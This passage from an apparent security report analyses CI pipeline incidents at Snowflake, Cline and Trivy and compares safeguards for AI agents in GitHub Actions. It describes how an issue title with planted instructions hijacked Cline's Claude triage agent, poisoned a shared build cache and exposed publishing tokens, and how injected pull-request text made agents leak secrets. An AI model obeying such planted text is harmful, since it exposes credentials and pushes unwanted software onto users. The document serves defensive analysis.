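Later reports confuse the two tools. Poireault describes the scan as using Copilot Autofix. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a public database of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in its entry on the case, *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository*, Autofix failed to detect the flaw. The entry classifies the case as an incident in which harm occurred, because an AI system gained unauthorized access to sensitive data. That description is strange because Wiz carried out the test through Snowflake's own disclosure program.

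The record is clearest for the security scan. According to the corrected post quoted by ITPro, the scan "analyzed the final PR revision, including the vulnerable workflow" and did not flag the injection. In the reply reported by The Next Web, GitHub addresses Autofix and does not dispute this.

Scanners could be expected to catch this flaw more reliably than people, since some already check workflow scripts for text supplied by strangers. Unblocked says that two of these, zizmor and actionlint, would almost certainly have caught it. After the Nx attack, the Nx team expected GitHub's CodeQL scanner to catch similar flaws before a merge. Snowflake's experience casts doubt on whether such scans are enough, but how much doubt depends on details that Wiz did not publish, such as which rules were switched on. A maintainer who sees a clean result should at least find out whether the scanner checks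 workflow files for this pattern.

### Why the edit looked like tidying

The pull request was titled "Update jira workflows", and a reviewer would have expected it to replace old code with simpler code. Unblocked argues that deleting the variable looked like that kind of change. The variable added a step between the title and the message to Jira, and nothing in the change explained why it was there. Removing it made the script simpler.

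The replacement may also have looked careful because it contained commands for cleaning up the title. Only someone who knew that GitHub inserts the title before those commands run would have seen that they were useless. Reviewers usually see just the changed lines and a few lines around them, so they may not see the trigger, which is normally near the top of the file and determines whether strangers can supply the title.

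Unblocked concludes from this that reviewers, both human and AI, need access to the history behind the code, which its product supplies. That history might well have helped. If the old pattern came from an earlier security fix, a reviewer who knew about the fix would have asked why it was safe to undo. But the new line also broke a published rule, so a reviewer or scanner that applied the rule could have rejected it without knowing the old version. A one-line comment next to the variable might also have been enough.

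GitHub has since given its own tools some of this memory. Smith (2026), in *GitHub's Security Autofix Agent Now Remembers What It Fixed*, reports that the newer, agent-based version of Autofix saves the patterns of its fixes and shares them with GitHub's AI code review. A later reviewer could then recognize a protection the agent had added, but the saved patterns would help less with one that a programmer wrote by hand years ago and never explained.

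### What combined commits hide

Many projects squash each pull request into a single commit to keep the main branch's history short, but that commit gives every line in it the same set of authors. Looking up the origin of Snowflake's unsafe line on the main branch leads to the combined commit, which carries Copilot's name, and Wiz traced the line no further.

In this case the separate commits were still visible on the pull request's page, so a reporter could correct the mistake within hours. But programmers often combine their commits on their own computers before uploading them, and then there may be no public record of the separate steps to check.

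Keeping every commit separate would solve only part of the problem, because a commit records which account made it, not who or what wrote each line. An agent on a programmer's computer usually commits under the programmer's name, and a co-author line appears only if the tool adds one and nobody removes it. The co-author line in Snowflake's history made Copilot look responsible for a file it had not changed, while other agents' work goes into repositories with no label. Luttwak said after the correction that attribution between humans and AI was "becoming a bit harder to establish" and that looking at a pull request's co-authors was not enough.

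The same caution applies to the "Generated with Claude Code" label on the Nx pull request and to statistics on agents' work. A researcher who identified that work by co-author lines would attribute the Snowflake flaw to Copilot and miss any flaw from an agent that left no such line. Merge rates for agents' changes can be wrong for the same reason.

Snowflake could repair the flaw by restoring the variable, without knowing who had removed it. Who removed it does matter for judging whether agents make pipelines less safe, and the flaw provides almost no evidence on that question. There is no good reason to count it as an agent's mistake, although an agent's involvement can't be ruled out.

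A project can keep better records by putting an agent's changes in their own pull requests, so that a combined commit doesn't mix them with a person's work. This gives maintainers more pull requests to handle, and it fails when a programmer edits the agent's code before committing it. More detailed records would have to come from the coding tools, as logs of which lines an agent proposed and which ones a person accepted or changed. In the Snowflake dispute, GitHub was best placed to hold such logs, but Wiz had blamed GitHub's own product.

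## Cline, 2025–2026: an issue-sorting agent and a stolen publishing credential

Nobody could establish whether an AI tool had written Snowflake's flaw, but an agent was certainly involved at Cline. The agent that sorted its issues ran inside the pipeline, and outsiders could give it instructions. Cline makes an open-source coding agent, which programmers use as a code editor extension or as a command-line program called the Cline CLI. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read each new GitHub issue and wrote a first response. On February 17, 2026, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish a version of the CLI that Cline had not made.

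Cline's post-mortem (2026) covers the flaw and the response to it. Its security advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV republishes as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), covers the release. Adnan Khan, the researcher who had posted the first warning about Nx, discovered the flaw. His account, *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), includes the company's replies to him.

### What the agent was allowed to do

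Cline built the workflow from a ready-made component that runs Claude in GitHub Actions. One setting let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue. Another let the agent run shell commands, and Khan also lists tools for editing files and fetching web pages. An agent that sorts issues has to read them, perhaps look at some code, and post a reply, so it has no obvious need to run arbitrary shell commands.

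The workflow put the issue's title into Claude's instructions. Passing the title in a variable, the usual fix for a shell script, doesn't help with an agent, because Claude still has to read the title to do its job and may follow an instruction it finds there. When Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository, Claude obeyed the planted instructions in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. A project can't rely on the agent to refuse, so it has to limit what the agent can do after reading something hostile.

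Cline had limited the job's token, which according to the post-mortem could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code. By Khan's account, the only secret directly exposed was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Nx could have stopped its attacker by restricting one job's token in roughly this way. Cline already had this restriction, but it did not help because the job could also leave files for other jobs.

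### A build cache shared with the release jobs

Every night, other workflows in the same repository built and published test versions of Cline's products, reusing downloaded packages from a cache. GitHub divides a repository's cache by branch, not by workflow. The sorting job ran on the default branch, so it could write to the cache that the nightly release jobs used, although it never used a cache for its own work.

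An outsider who controlled the agent could therefore replace the saved packages with altered ones. The next nightly job would load them and run the outsider's code, this time on a runner that held the publishing credentials. GitHub doesn't allow a job to overwrite an existing cache entry, which used to make the replacement slow. Khan writes that GitHub's November 2025 change to how it clears full caches removed most of that delay.

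A reviewer would have had trouble seeing this in the December change, because the new workflow file did not mention a cache and the nightly workflows did not mention the agent. Even someone who read all the files side by side would have needed to know already how GitHub divides its caches.

GitHub's June 2026 restriction on cache writes would probably have blocked this attack route. Cline had already closed it by removing the cache from the jobs that handle publishing credentials, which adds a few minutes of building each night. Cline's production release workflow had never used the cache, so the attack had to go through the nightly jobs.

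### Why a nightly credential could publish a production release

Projects often guard their nightly versions less carefully than their main releases because they expect few people to install them. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and told Khan in February that this had "helped reduce exposure." But the approval protected the workflow, and a thief with a publishing credential can publish without using the workflow, so the exposure depends on which releases the registry will accept from that credential.

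Khan explains that Cline's nightly publishing credentials could also publish its production releases on the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm. Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the independent OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension, tie a credential to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and the same publisher owned both the nightly and production extensions. npm can limit a credential to one package, but Cline published its nightly and production CLI as versions of the same package, so the limit made no difference.

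Storing the nightly and production credentials as separate secrets would not have changed this, because either one would have given access to the same account or package. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a different name, from an account with no rights over the production releases. A stolen nightly credential could then have harmed only the people who had chosen to install nightly versions. Users would have to switch to a new package name, but that seems a minor inconvenience when the extension alone had five million installations.

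### Five weeks of unanswered reports

Khan reported the flaw eleven days after Cline introduced it. He used GitHub's private reporting channel, which Nx had lacked, and wrote to the security address on Cline's website the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
| January 8 | Khan writes to a Cline developer |
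| January 18 | Khan messages Cline's chief executive on X |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| February 7 | Khan emails again and gets a ticket number |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced its credentials |
| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work |
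| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that all the old credentials are invalid |
| February 17 | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of the CLI with an old credential |

On February 9, Cline made the repair in half an hour by deleting a workflow. It could have done this on January 1 without working out the rest of the attack, which makes the delay harder to excuse. The company later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that getting its attention should not have required publishing the report.

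### The token that survived the cleanup

Unlike Nx's revert, Cline's removal of the workflow was effective, but any credential already copied would still work. The company therefore had to revoke every credential the nightly jobs had held. It did so for the two extension stores, but on npm, according to the post-mortem, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

Cline checked its work by looking at npm's page for managing the organization's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one, probably because that token belonged to a single npm account. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the unauthorized release came from an account with a Cline email address, and concluded that the attacker had probably taken that account's token. A better check would have been to try the exposed token and confirm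 that npm rejected it, which would have worked wherever npm listed the token.

Cline got a second chance on February 10, when the sender of an anonymous email claimed to hold valid credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the credentials and audited its releases. Every version in the two extension stores matched a tagged release in its repository, and all 41 versions on npm matched the source code. The audit was good evidence that nobody had published an unauthorized release by then, but it could not show whether someone still had a credential to use later.

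Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that Cline replaced its credentials a second time on February 11. In the correction it sent to Khan on the day of the unauthorized release, Cline mentioned only the February 9 attempt and regretted "treating our rotation as complete." Cline probably either made no second attempt to replace its npm credentials or missed the same token again.

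npm had recently made forgotten tokens less dangerous. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), tokens of an older type stopped working on December 9, 2025, and new tokens that can publish may last at most 90 days. An expiry date limits how long a mistake like Cline's can matter, but the attacker needed only eight days after the cleanup. Trivy, an open-source security scanner, also suffered in 2026 from a credential change that it had not completed.

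### What version 2.3.0 did

The unauthorized release appeared at 3:26 AM Pacific time on February 17. Its only change from the previous version was an added instruction that made npm install a second program, OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that can execute commands and read files on its user's machine. The advisory describes it as legitimate software that Cline's users had not agreed to install. The Cline program was identical to the one in version 2.2.3, and the editor extensions were not affected. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) reports that Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked.

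Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 AM and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, about eight hours after 2.3.0 had appeared. In that time, programmers and automated systems downloaded 2.3.0 roughly 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, an article by the security company StepSecurity (Likhith, 2026). This was ordinary traffic for the package, which Plate found had 418,545 downloads over the 30 days ending on February 17, or an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker didn't have to lure anyone, because people were installing Cline anyway. Some of the downloads did install OpenClaw, since Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

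The danger to users depends on whether OpenClaw started running. Likhith warns of a background service that survives a restart and gives an attacker lasting access to the machine. Plate, of another security company, Endor Labs, writes that the release neither installed nor started that service. His account is more specific to this release, while Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is set up. Likhith also mentions a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the release fetched the latest version, which should already have had the fix.

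Plate says users of 2.3.0 do not need to replace their passwords and keys, but Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, advises replacing any that were accessible on the affected machine. Plate's advice seems sufficient if OpenClaw was installed but never started, though replacing the credentials is still a reasonable precaution on a machine that held important ones.

The official ratings also differ. The advisory rates the severity as low, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) classifies the same release as embedded malicious code. The low rating is fair for the effect on users, but the attacker could have added any other instruction just as easily. If the attacker had used the extension stores' credentials before February 9, a malicious update could have reached far more people, many of whom had automatic updates switched on.

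### How the missing provenance record gave the release away

StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged version 2.3.0 at 3:40 AM, 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith names two warning signs besides the added instruction: an ordinary npm account had published the release, and it had no provenance record. Cline's pipeline usually published releases through trusted publishing, with provenance records. Endor Labs' system detected the same differences when it compared the release with the preceding version.

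Even so, the release stayed up for almost eight hours. The monitoring companies could detect it but couldn't remove it, and, as with Nx, neither npm nor most users' computers required a record. A programmer could check for records by hand, but Plate points out this is feasible only for packages a project chooses directly. Those packages bring in hundreds or thousands of others, so he wants npm and similar tools to offer a setting that rejects any version without a record, or at least does so when earlier versions had records. The second rule would have stopped 2.3.0 without blocking the many packages that never had records.

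StepSecurity instead recommends waiting before installing new package versions. Its product blocks them for two days by default, which would have been more than enough here. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it depends on someone else finding the problem in the meantime. Monitoring systems like StepSecurity's can do this without anyone being harmed first.

The sources disagree about when Cline adopted trusted publishing. The advisory presents it as part of the repair. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases used it. Plate also believes it was already in place, and shows a nightly version published that way. The number at the end of that version's name appears to be a timestamp for 4:17 AM on February 17, after the unauthorized release but about seven hours before Cline's repair. If so, trusted publishing was working before the repair, at least for nightly versions.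 Likhith's claim that all earlier releases used it is less certain, because Cline told Khan on February 11 that its organization's accounts had published every npm version, which sounds like publishing with tokens.

Either way, npm still accepted the old token. A project that switches to trusted publishing has to block publishing with tokens in a separate step. npm's documentation strongly recommends this step, and Nx had taken it after its own attack. As far as Plate could tell from the package's public data, Cline had not. If it had, the token could not have been used to publish, even though Cline had failed to revoke it.

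### Who took the token, and when

Cline has confirmed that outsiders could manipulate the agent, that this could give them access to the publishing credentials, and that an unauthorized party used the npm token on February 17. The post-mortem describes the route through the cache as something an attacker could do, while The Hacker News treats it as what happened. The Hacker News is probably right, but the evidence comes from people outside Cline.

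After reporting the flaw, Khan monitored Cline's public pipeline records and found that nightly release jobs had failed strangely between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched the traces of a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He concluded that somebody had tampered with the cache, but he couldn't tell whether they had gained access through the issue-sorting agent.

Michael Bargury, another security researcher, then searched an archive of public GitHub activity using an AI tool. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), he reports that on January 27 an unknown account opened an issue in Cline's repository with instructions for the agent in its title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error." The original title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests on a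 copy of the repository, and he confirmed to Bargury that it had been public until recently.

Bargury infers that the attacker found the flaw by watching Khan's activity. The borrowed wording makes this more likely than an independent discovery, although other researchers had already publicly described the general weakness. He is less convincing when he dates the credential theft to the minute the issue opened. If the attacker used the cache, the credentials could leak only when a nightly job next loaded it, and the failures Khan noticed began several days later.

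Khan's disclosure probably came too late to help a thief. It got the workflow removed, and by February 17, when the attacker used a token taken earlier, the workflow had been gone for eight days. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, which makes the disclosure look more responsible than it probably was. Khan's public test copy and Cline's silence are better candidates for blame. If Cline had acted on his first report within three weeks, the agent would no longer have been running when the issue of January 27 appeared.

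The attacker's purpose is still unknown. Bargury thinks the release was a demonstration, partly because OpenClaw is harmless software and partly because the same account had just tested a repository in which the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. Plate thought it seemed more like a prank. The anonymous email would fit either reading, since a thief planning serious harm would be unlikely to announce that the credentials still worked. Even a demonstration would be an attack, because the release installed software on strangers' computers without their permission. Nobody has shown that the person who opened the issue also sent the email or published the release, and several people could have copied the same token.

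### What Cline changed

Cline removed the issue-sorting workflow and similar ones that reviewed pull requests on February 9. It said it was working on a safer design for any future automation, with stricter limits on what the agent could access. Companies that supply such agents have since added their own protections. Cline also promised to answer security reports promptly, and its website now has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page for submitting them.

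Cline revoked the right npm token on February 17 and, according to the advisory, now publishes from its pipeline with provenance records. Nightly jobs therefore have no long-lived npm token to leak, but this change alone does not reduce what those jobs can do. The nightly version that Plate examined was released through trusted publishing under the same package name as the production releases, so npm accepted Cline's nightly pipeline as a legitimate publisher of the package everybody installs. An attacker who altered a nightly job might therefore publish through it directly. Nx reduced this risk by requiring a person to approve each release. Keeping the shared cache out of the publishing jobs is therefore as important as removing the token.

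## Safeguards for agents that run inside pipelines

Outsiders could also manipulate pipeline agents in projects other than Cline. In 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that text in a pull request could make agents from three vendors reveal credentials while running in GitHub Actions. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* identifies the agents as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. Many projects run such agents with the `pull_request_target` trigger because the agents need secrets, so the secrets and the outsider's text are in the same job.

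### What the vendors changed

Google announced two changes to Gemini CLI on April 24, in an advisory that OSV republishes as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Previously, when the agent ran unattended in a pipeline, it trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. If the folder held a stranger's pull request, the stranger could have written those settings. Since version 0.39.1, the project has to declare the folder trusted before the agent loads settings from it.

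The other change is that the new version of Gemini CLI enforces the details of the allowlist, the list of tools and commands an agent may use, in the mode that skips permission prompts. Earlier versions ignored those details in this mode, so a project that allowed one harmless shell command in effect allowed every shell command. The advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. Google warned that the changes would break some existing workflows.

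A maintainer can undo the first repair with one line that turns trust back on. Google tells projects that handle text from strangers to follow its hardening guide before adding that line. A maintainer who skips the guide and adds the line to get a broken workflow running again will be about as exposed as before.

Anthropic's component for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions had a similar problem. It fetched a pull request's code and read a configuration file from it, which let the pull request's author run programs on the runner. Since version 1.0.74, the component has read these settings from the pull request's target branch instead, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*. GitHub's protection for `pull_request_target` works similarly.

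Anthropic's advisory, which OSV republishes as *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), rates this flaw as medium severity. An attack also needed a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the agent. Projects that followed a movable version tag got the fix automatically, while those that had pinned an older version had to upgrade.

Microsoft (2026) found another gap: Claude Code's protections for secrets covered shell commands but not its file-reading tool. In version 2.1.128, Anthropic blocked the tool's access to sensitive system files. Microsoft advises treating a workflow as high-risk if its agent reads untrusted text and also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to send data out. The Cline agent met both conditions.

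GitHub does not appear to have published a comparable advisory for Copilot, so outsiders can't easily tell what GitHub fixed. GitHub says that Copilot responds only to comments from people with write access and, in its advice to administrators, that Copilot's sessions can't read the secrets stored for GitHub Actions. The write-access rule does not make the other text Copilot reads safe, such as a bug report that a maintainer asks it to work on.

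The fixes to Gemini CLI and Claude Code were worthwhile, but they mostly stop outsiders from changing an agent's settings or using tools that the project meant to restrict. The agent may still follow instructions in text it has to read.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the designers of GitHub Agentic Workflows expect an agent to try to read and change things it shouldn't, and to misuse the channels it legitimately has. They therefore let the agent read the repository and request changes, but have other jobs make the changes.

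Khelifi and colleagues give an example from KubeStellar's console project, where an agent runs when somebody assigns Copilot to an issue. The settings at the top of the agent's Markdown file define that trigger and let the agent add at most three labels. The text below the settings specifies which two labels to add and when to do nothing.

The developer first compiles the file into a workflow file called a "lock file". The compiler checks the settings, rejects expressions that contain secrets, and pins the actions the workflow uses. On request, it also runs scanners including zizmor and actionlint, the two that Unblocked thought would have caught Snowflake's flaw.

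When an event triggers the workflow, an initial job checks whether the person who caused the event has the required role. Workflows that respond to pull requests ignore those from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Another step strips the text of the issue or pull request of links to unapproved sites, control characters and anything over a size limit. This makes it harder to hide instructions, but a plainly worded instruction would get through.

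The agent then runs in a container, a sealed-off part of the runner, with a read-only job token. A firewall limits which internet addresses it can reach. A separate program holds the key for the AI model and forwards the agent's requests, so the agent never has access to the key. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that, by default, a run can also spend no more than $10 on AI use.

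In the labeling example, the agent can't label the issue under this design. It writes a request to a file, and the remaining steps happen after it has stopped:

1. Fixed rules check that the workflow's author allowed this kind of change and that the agent has not asked for too many. They also remove secrets and unwanted links.
2. A second AI agent looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes. It can't change the repository. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops.
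3. A separate job, whose token can change issues but not code, adds the labels. An author can require a person's approval before any job of this kind.

The fixed rules are a more dependable check than the second agent. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the second agent normally uses the same AI model as the first, with different instructions. It reads output that an attacker may have influenced, so text that fools the first agent might also fool the second. It's still useful as an extra check, and projects can add conventional scanners to it.

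These protections work only if the project leaves them in place. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover write permissions given directly to the agent, or custom jobs that a project adds. KubeStellar's file directly gives the agent write access to issues, although the separate labeling job should make that unnecessary. The compiler's strict mode, which is on by default, forbids such permissions, so the project probably switched it off or used an older version.

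Read-only access can also be too much, because an agent that can read private code and post public comments can leak that code. In July 2026, iMasters' *GitHub Agentic Workflows* (2026) reported that the security company Noma Security had used an issue in a public repository to get private code out of a company. According to Rojas, the October release added isolated areas meant to prevent leaks when a workflow spans several repositories. A simpler precaution is to give an agent that answers the public no access to private repositories.

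### Where people review the .NET runtime's agents

The .NET runtime project's three maintenance agents run on independent schedules. They pass information through issues, pull requests and records of earlier runs, and don't start one another.

| Agent | What it reads | What it produces | Where people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure scanning, every 12 hours | Failed test runs | Issues describing the failures | No required review before the repair agent reads an issue |
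| Repair | Those issues and the project's technical guidance | Draft pull requests, or requests for help from the code's owners | Before merging a repair |
| Feedback, daily | The other agents' work and maintainers' comments | A draft pull request that changes the agents' instructions | Before merging new instructions |

Khelifi and colleagues describe no approval step between the first two agents, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a wrong repair. That wastes some computing and a reviewer's time, but the repair stays a draft until a person accepts it. Putting the review after the repair seems reasonable for tests that fail every day.

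One incident went through the whole loop. After maintainers rejected an attempt to change a cryptography test for one platform, the feedback agent proposed a rule that would send such cases to the specialists responsible for that code. The workflow failed to push the proposed change and saved it as an issue instead. A later pull request added the rule after human review.

New instructions deserve more careful review than repairs, because a bad instruction affects every later run rather than one piece of code. They are also harder to review, since the instruction files that Khelifi and colleagues studied had a median length of about 557 words and scored as difficult to read. A project that copies this arrangement should also ensure that its feedback agent takes advice only from maintainers, because anyone can normally comment in a public repository.

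Of the 365 projects in the study, 108 used at least one agent instruction file from another repository. Changes to such a file don't affect a project's workflows until someone imports and compiles the new version, which is a good time to read it. A maintainer who treats the import as a routine update could give the agent new instructions without noticing.

### Approval before Copilot's code runs

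A different safeguard applies when Copilot works as a coding agent and opens pull requests. GitHub (2025) announced in April 2025 that Copilot's changes would no longer start pipeline runs automatically. GitHub reused the approval mechanism it already had for forks.

Approval is still required by default, but since March 2026 a repository's administrators have been able to turn this requirement off, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. GitHub's instructions for the setting warn that turning approval off "may allow unreviewed code written by Copilot to gain write access" to the repository or to reach its secrets. GitHub also tells reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially closely before they approve a run.

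GitHub has different rules for approving a run and approving a merge. Where a project requires approvals before merging, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request doesn't count, so someone else has to review it. Anyone with write access can approve a run with one click, including the person who gave Copilot the task. A program with the right permission can also approve runs through GitHub's API, so a project that wants a human to decide must keep that permission from its agents.

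GitHub's AI reviewer can now approve a pull request that it assesses as ready, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review*. A project that relies on approvals before merging should check whether at least one has to come from a person.

Requiring approval for runs guards against harm between the time Copilot writes code and the time somebody reviews it. That risk is real, but none of the failures at Nx, Snowflake and Cline happened that way. The unsafe workflow edits at Nx and Snowflake became dangerous only after people merged them, and Cline's agent did its damage from inside the pipeline, without proposing any code. The rule would have given a reviewer at Nx another chance to notice the title check, but the reviewer would have seen the same few harmless-looking lines.

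### Anthropic's production gate

Anthropic's guidance puts the main stop much later, at the release to production. Its "governing principle" is that an agent may act up to the production gate but cannot pass it. Its example is an insurance company's customer portal, where the agent has tools for releasing a version, checking its health and rolling it back.

In development, the agent may release anything. In staging, the rehearsal system, a release needs either an engineer's approval or a merge into the main branch, which counts as approval. The agent then waits five minutes and rolls the release back if more than 1 percent of requests to any part of the portal fail with a server error. In production, the agent can prepare a release, but only the release manager can authorize it, through a change ticket.

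The one exception to the rule is that the agent may roll back production without asking. Anthropic treats this as a decision that people have made in advance, and wants teams to rehearse rollbacks regularly in staging. The exception is sensible because waiting for a manager during an outage could do more harm than an unnecessary rollback. But a rollback can bring back an old security flaw, so a team should limit which versions the agent can restore.

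Anthropic also recommends that an agent's unattended runs use the agent's own identity. The pipeline's log then separates the agent's actions from those of the engineer who started it. Snowflake's commit history was not enough to answer that kind of question. However, such a log would cover only the agent's work in the pipeline.

The production check runs inside Claude Code and examines each release the agent tries to make, so it can't stop a release by another program that has obtained the production token. Cline's approval rule for production releases had the same limit. The insurer's deployment server should therefore also verify the ticket.

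### The case for fewer approvals

While an agent waits for someone to approve a run, it can't learn from the result. GitHub's stated reason for the March option is that holding runs slows down checking Copilot's work, and some teams would rather iterate faster "despite the risks." Copilot may write several versions of a change in an hour, and a maintainer who has to approve a test run for each one will probably stop reading them carefully.

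GitHub had already reduced this problem by having Copilot run the project's tests and several security scans before it asks for a review, according to *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). Copilot's session has no access to the pipeline's secrets, so these checks give it much of the feedback at less risk. Waiving approval mainly helps with tests that only the full pipeline can run, and some of those need the secrets that make the waiver dangerous.

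Others want agents to do far more. *Can one agent start another?* (Houwing, 2026) describes a "dark factory" in which a few people direct agents that plan, write, review, secure and deploy the software. Carvana, an online car dealer, told GitHub (2026) that it was confident using agents on changes across several repositories because of the controls built into Agentic Workflows.

GitHub's own project comes close to this in places. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026), a blog series that Copilot writes, describes an agent called Issue Monster, which runs about every 40 minutes, picks suitable issues and assigns them to Copilot. It completed ten runs in a row without an error. By default, a person must still approve the pipeline run before it executes Copilot's code. If the project waived that approval, Copilot's code could run with nobody involved after the issue was opened.

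The series also has examples where light supervision looks fine. One agent removes up to five unused functions at a time and submits the change as a pull request. Three of its last five runs had failed. The blog presents this as healthy caution, which is too favorable because it also attributes the failures to errors in the agent's logic. But the failures did no apparent harm, and a maintainer could check a successful change in minutes. Light supervision seems reasonable here because the changes are small and easy to undo, which is a better argument for autonomy than a high success rate.

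A compromise is to let software decide which actions need a person's approval. GitHub (2026) announced in October that an AI model in Copilot's tools for programmers can check each request to run a command or open a file, allow the clearly safe ones, and send the rest to the user. For changes to issues, agents rate their own confidence, and GitHub can apply the high-confidence changes automatically. GitHub (2026) suggests that a small team might let its agent work alone while a busy public repository holds changes for review.

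This saves attention when the agent makes a mistake on its own. It's less useful against an attacker, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may be confident about it. GitHub calls the approvals for issues "a workflow convenience, not a security control." An agent with permission to change an issue can make the change directly, without suggesting it first.

Looser approval is easiest to defend where a run has a read-only token, no secrets and no way to affect a later release, because manual approval adds little protection there. The case is much weaker where test jobs hold publishing credentials, and a project in that position would do better to remove the credentials before loosening approval.

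### Text, permissions and shared credentials

The failures described so far combined three weaknesses: text from strangers that a program or agent treated as instructions, permissions broader than the task needed, and credentials that gave access to more than one thing. Each design handles some of these weaknesses better than others.

| Design | Instructions in strangers' text | Permissions that are too broad | Shared credentials |
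|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Gemini CLI and Claude Code | Close particular openings | Enforce limits, if the project sets good ones | Leave them shared |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Limits what a misled agent can do | Read-only by default, but projects can override it | Keeps secrets from the agent, not from other jobs |
| Approval of Copilot's runs | A person may notice the result | Leaves the run's permissions unchanged | Delays code that could reach them |
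| Anthropic's production gate | Stops a misled agent from releasing | Separate tools for each environment | Works if each credential is truly separate |

Agentic Workflows has the best design against planted text because it does not depend on the agent recognizing an attack. It would probably have stopped the attack on Cline. A misled agent could still affect later runs, because some of GitHub's own agents save notes in a cache for their next run, and those notes could contain bad advice. A project should clear the notes after a suspicious run and keep release jobs from loading them.

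Permissions are the easiest of the three to fix, but they are also the easiest to get wrong again because any maintainer can loosen them to make a workflow run. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) similarly argues that GitHub's recent security changes will work only if projects adopt them. Safe defaults help most here because they also protect maintainers who never check their settings.

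None of the four designs fully solves the problem of shared credentials. Anthropic's separate tokens come closest, but separate credentials can still give access to the same package, as they did at Cline. Separate tokens help only if the server grants them different access. A team can check this by trying the staging token on the production system, which should reject it.

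## Trivy, 2026: how one project's pipeline compromise reached others

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it on every build through a ready-made action, trivy-action. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to this action. The attackers who compromised Trivy changed code that other organizations' pipelines load, collected those organizations' credentials, and used them to publish malicious versions of other software. This differs from the attacks on Nx and Cline, where attackers used a stolen publishing credential against the project they had taken it from.

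### A token that worked across Aqua's repositories

The flaw was in a workflow called API Diff Check, which used the `pull_request_target` trigger and executed code from strangers' pull requests, an ordinary "pwn request". *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026) dates the workflow to October 2025.

The job also had access to a personal access token for aqua-bot, Aqua's automation account. Proulx counted at least 33 workflows that relied on this token, which allowed changes to several of Aqua's repositories. Unlike the job token stolen at Nx, it didn't expire within hours. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* ranks the job token as the most preferred option and broad personal tokens as the least.

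The security company BoostSecurity, which published Proulx's article, had found the flaw on November 29, 2025, while scanning public repositories. Neither his article nor BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026), which reconstructs the theft, mentions a warning to Aqua. Shortly after midnight UTC on February 27, 2026, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request against Trivy and closed it a minute later. BoostSecurity thinks the attacker had the token by 00:28.

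On March 1, someone used a stolen token to delete most of Trivy's releases and replace its repository with an empty one. Aqua restored the repository that evening.

### The credential change that left a way back in

Aqua Security disclosed the attack on March 1 and replaced its credentials. The company acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it missed some of them and that the attackers still had access through those.

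OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the official vulnerability record, explains more specifically that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once and took a few days to replace them. Meanwhile, an attacker with one working token could have collected the new secrets as Aqua created them. Cline's mistake was missing a token, but revoking credentials gradually can expose even the ones a company replaces correctly.

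This explanation is likely, but according to the record it only "could have" happened, and Aqua has not shown which credential the attackers used. Proulx, writing the day after the March 19 attack, said how they regained access was an open question.

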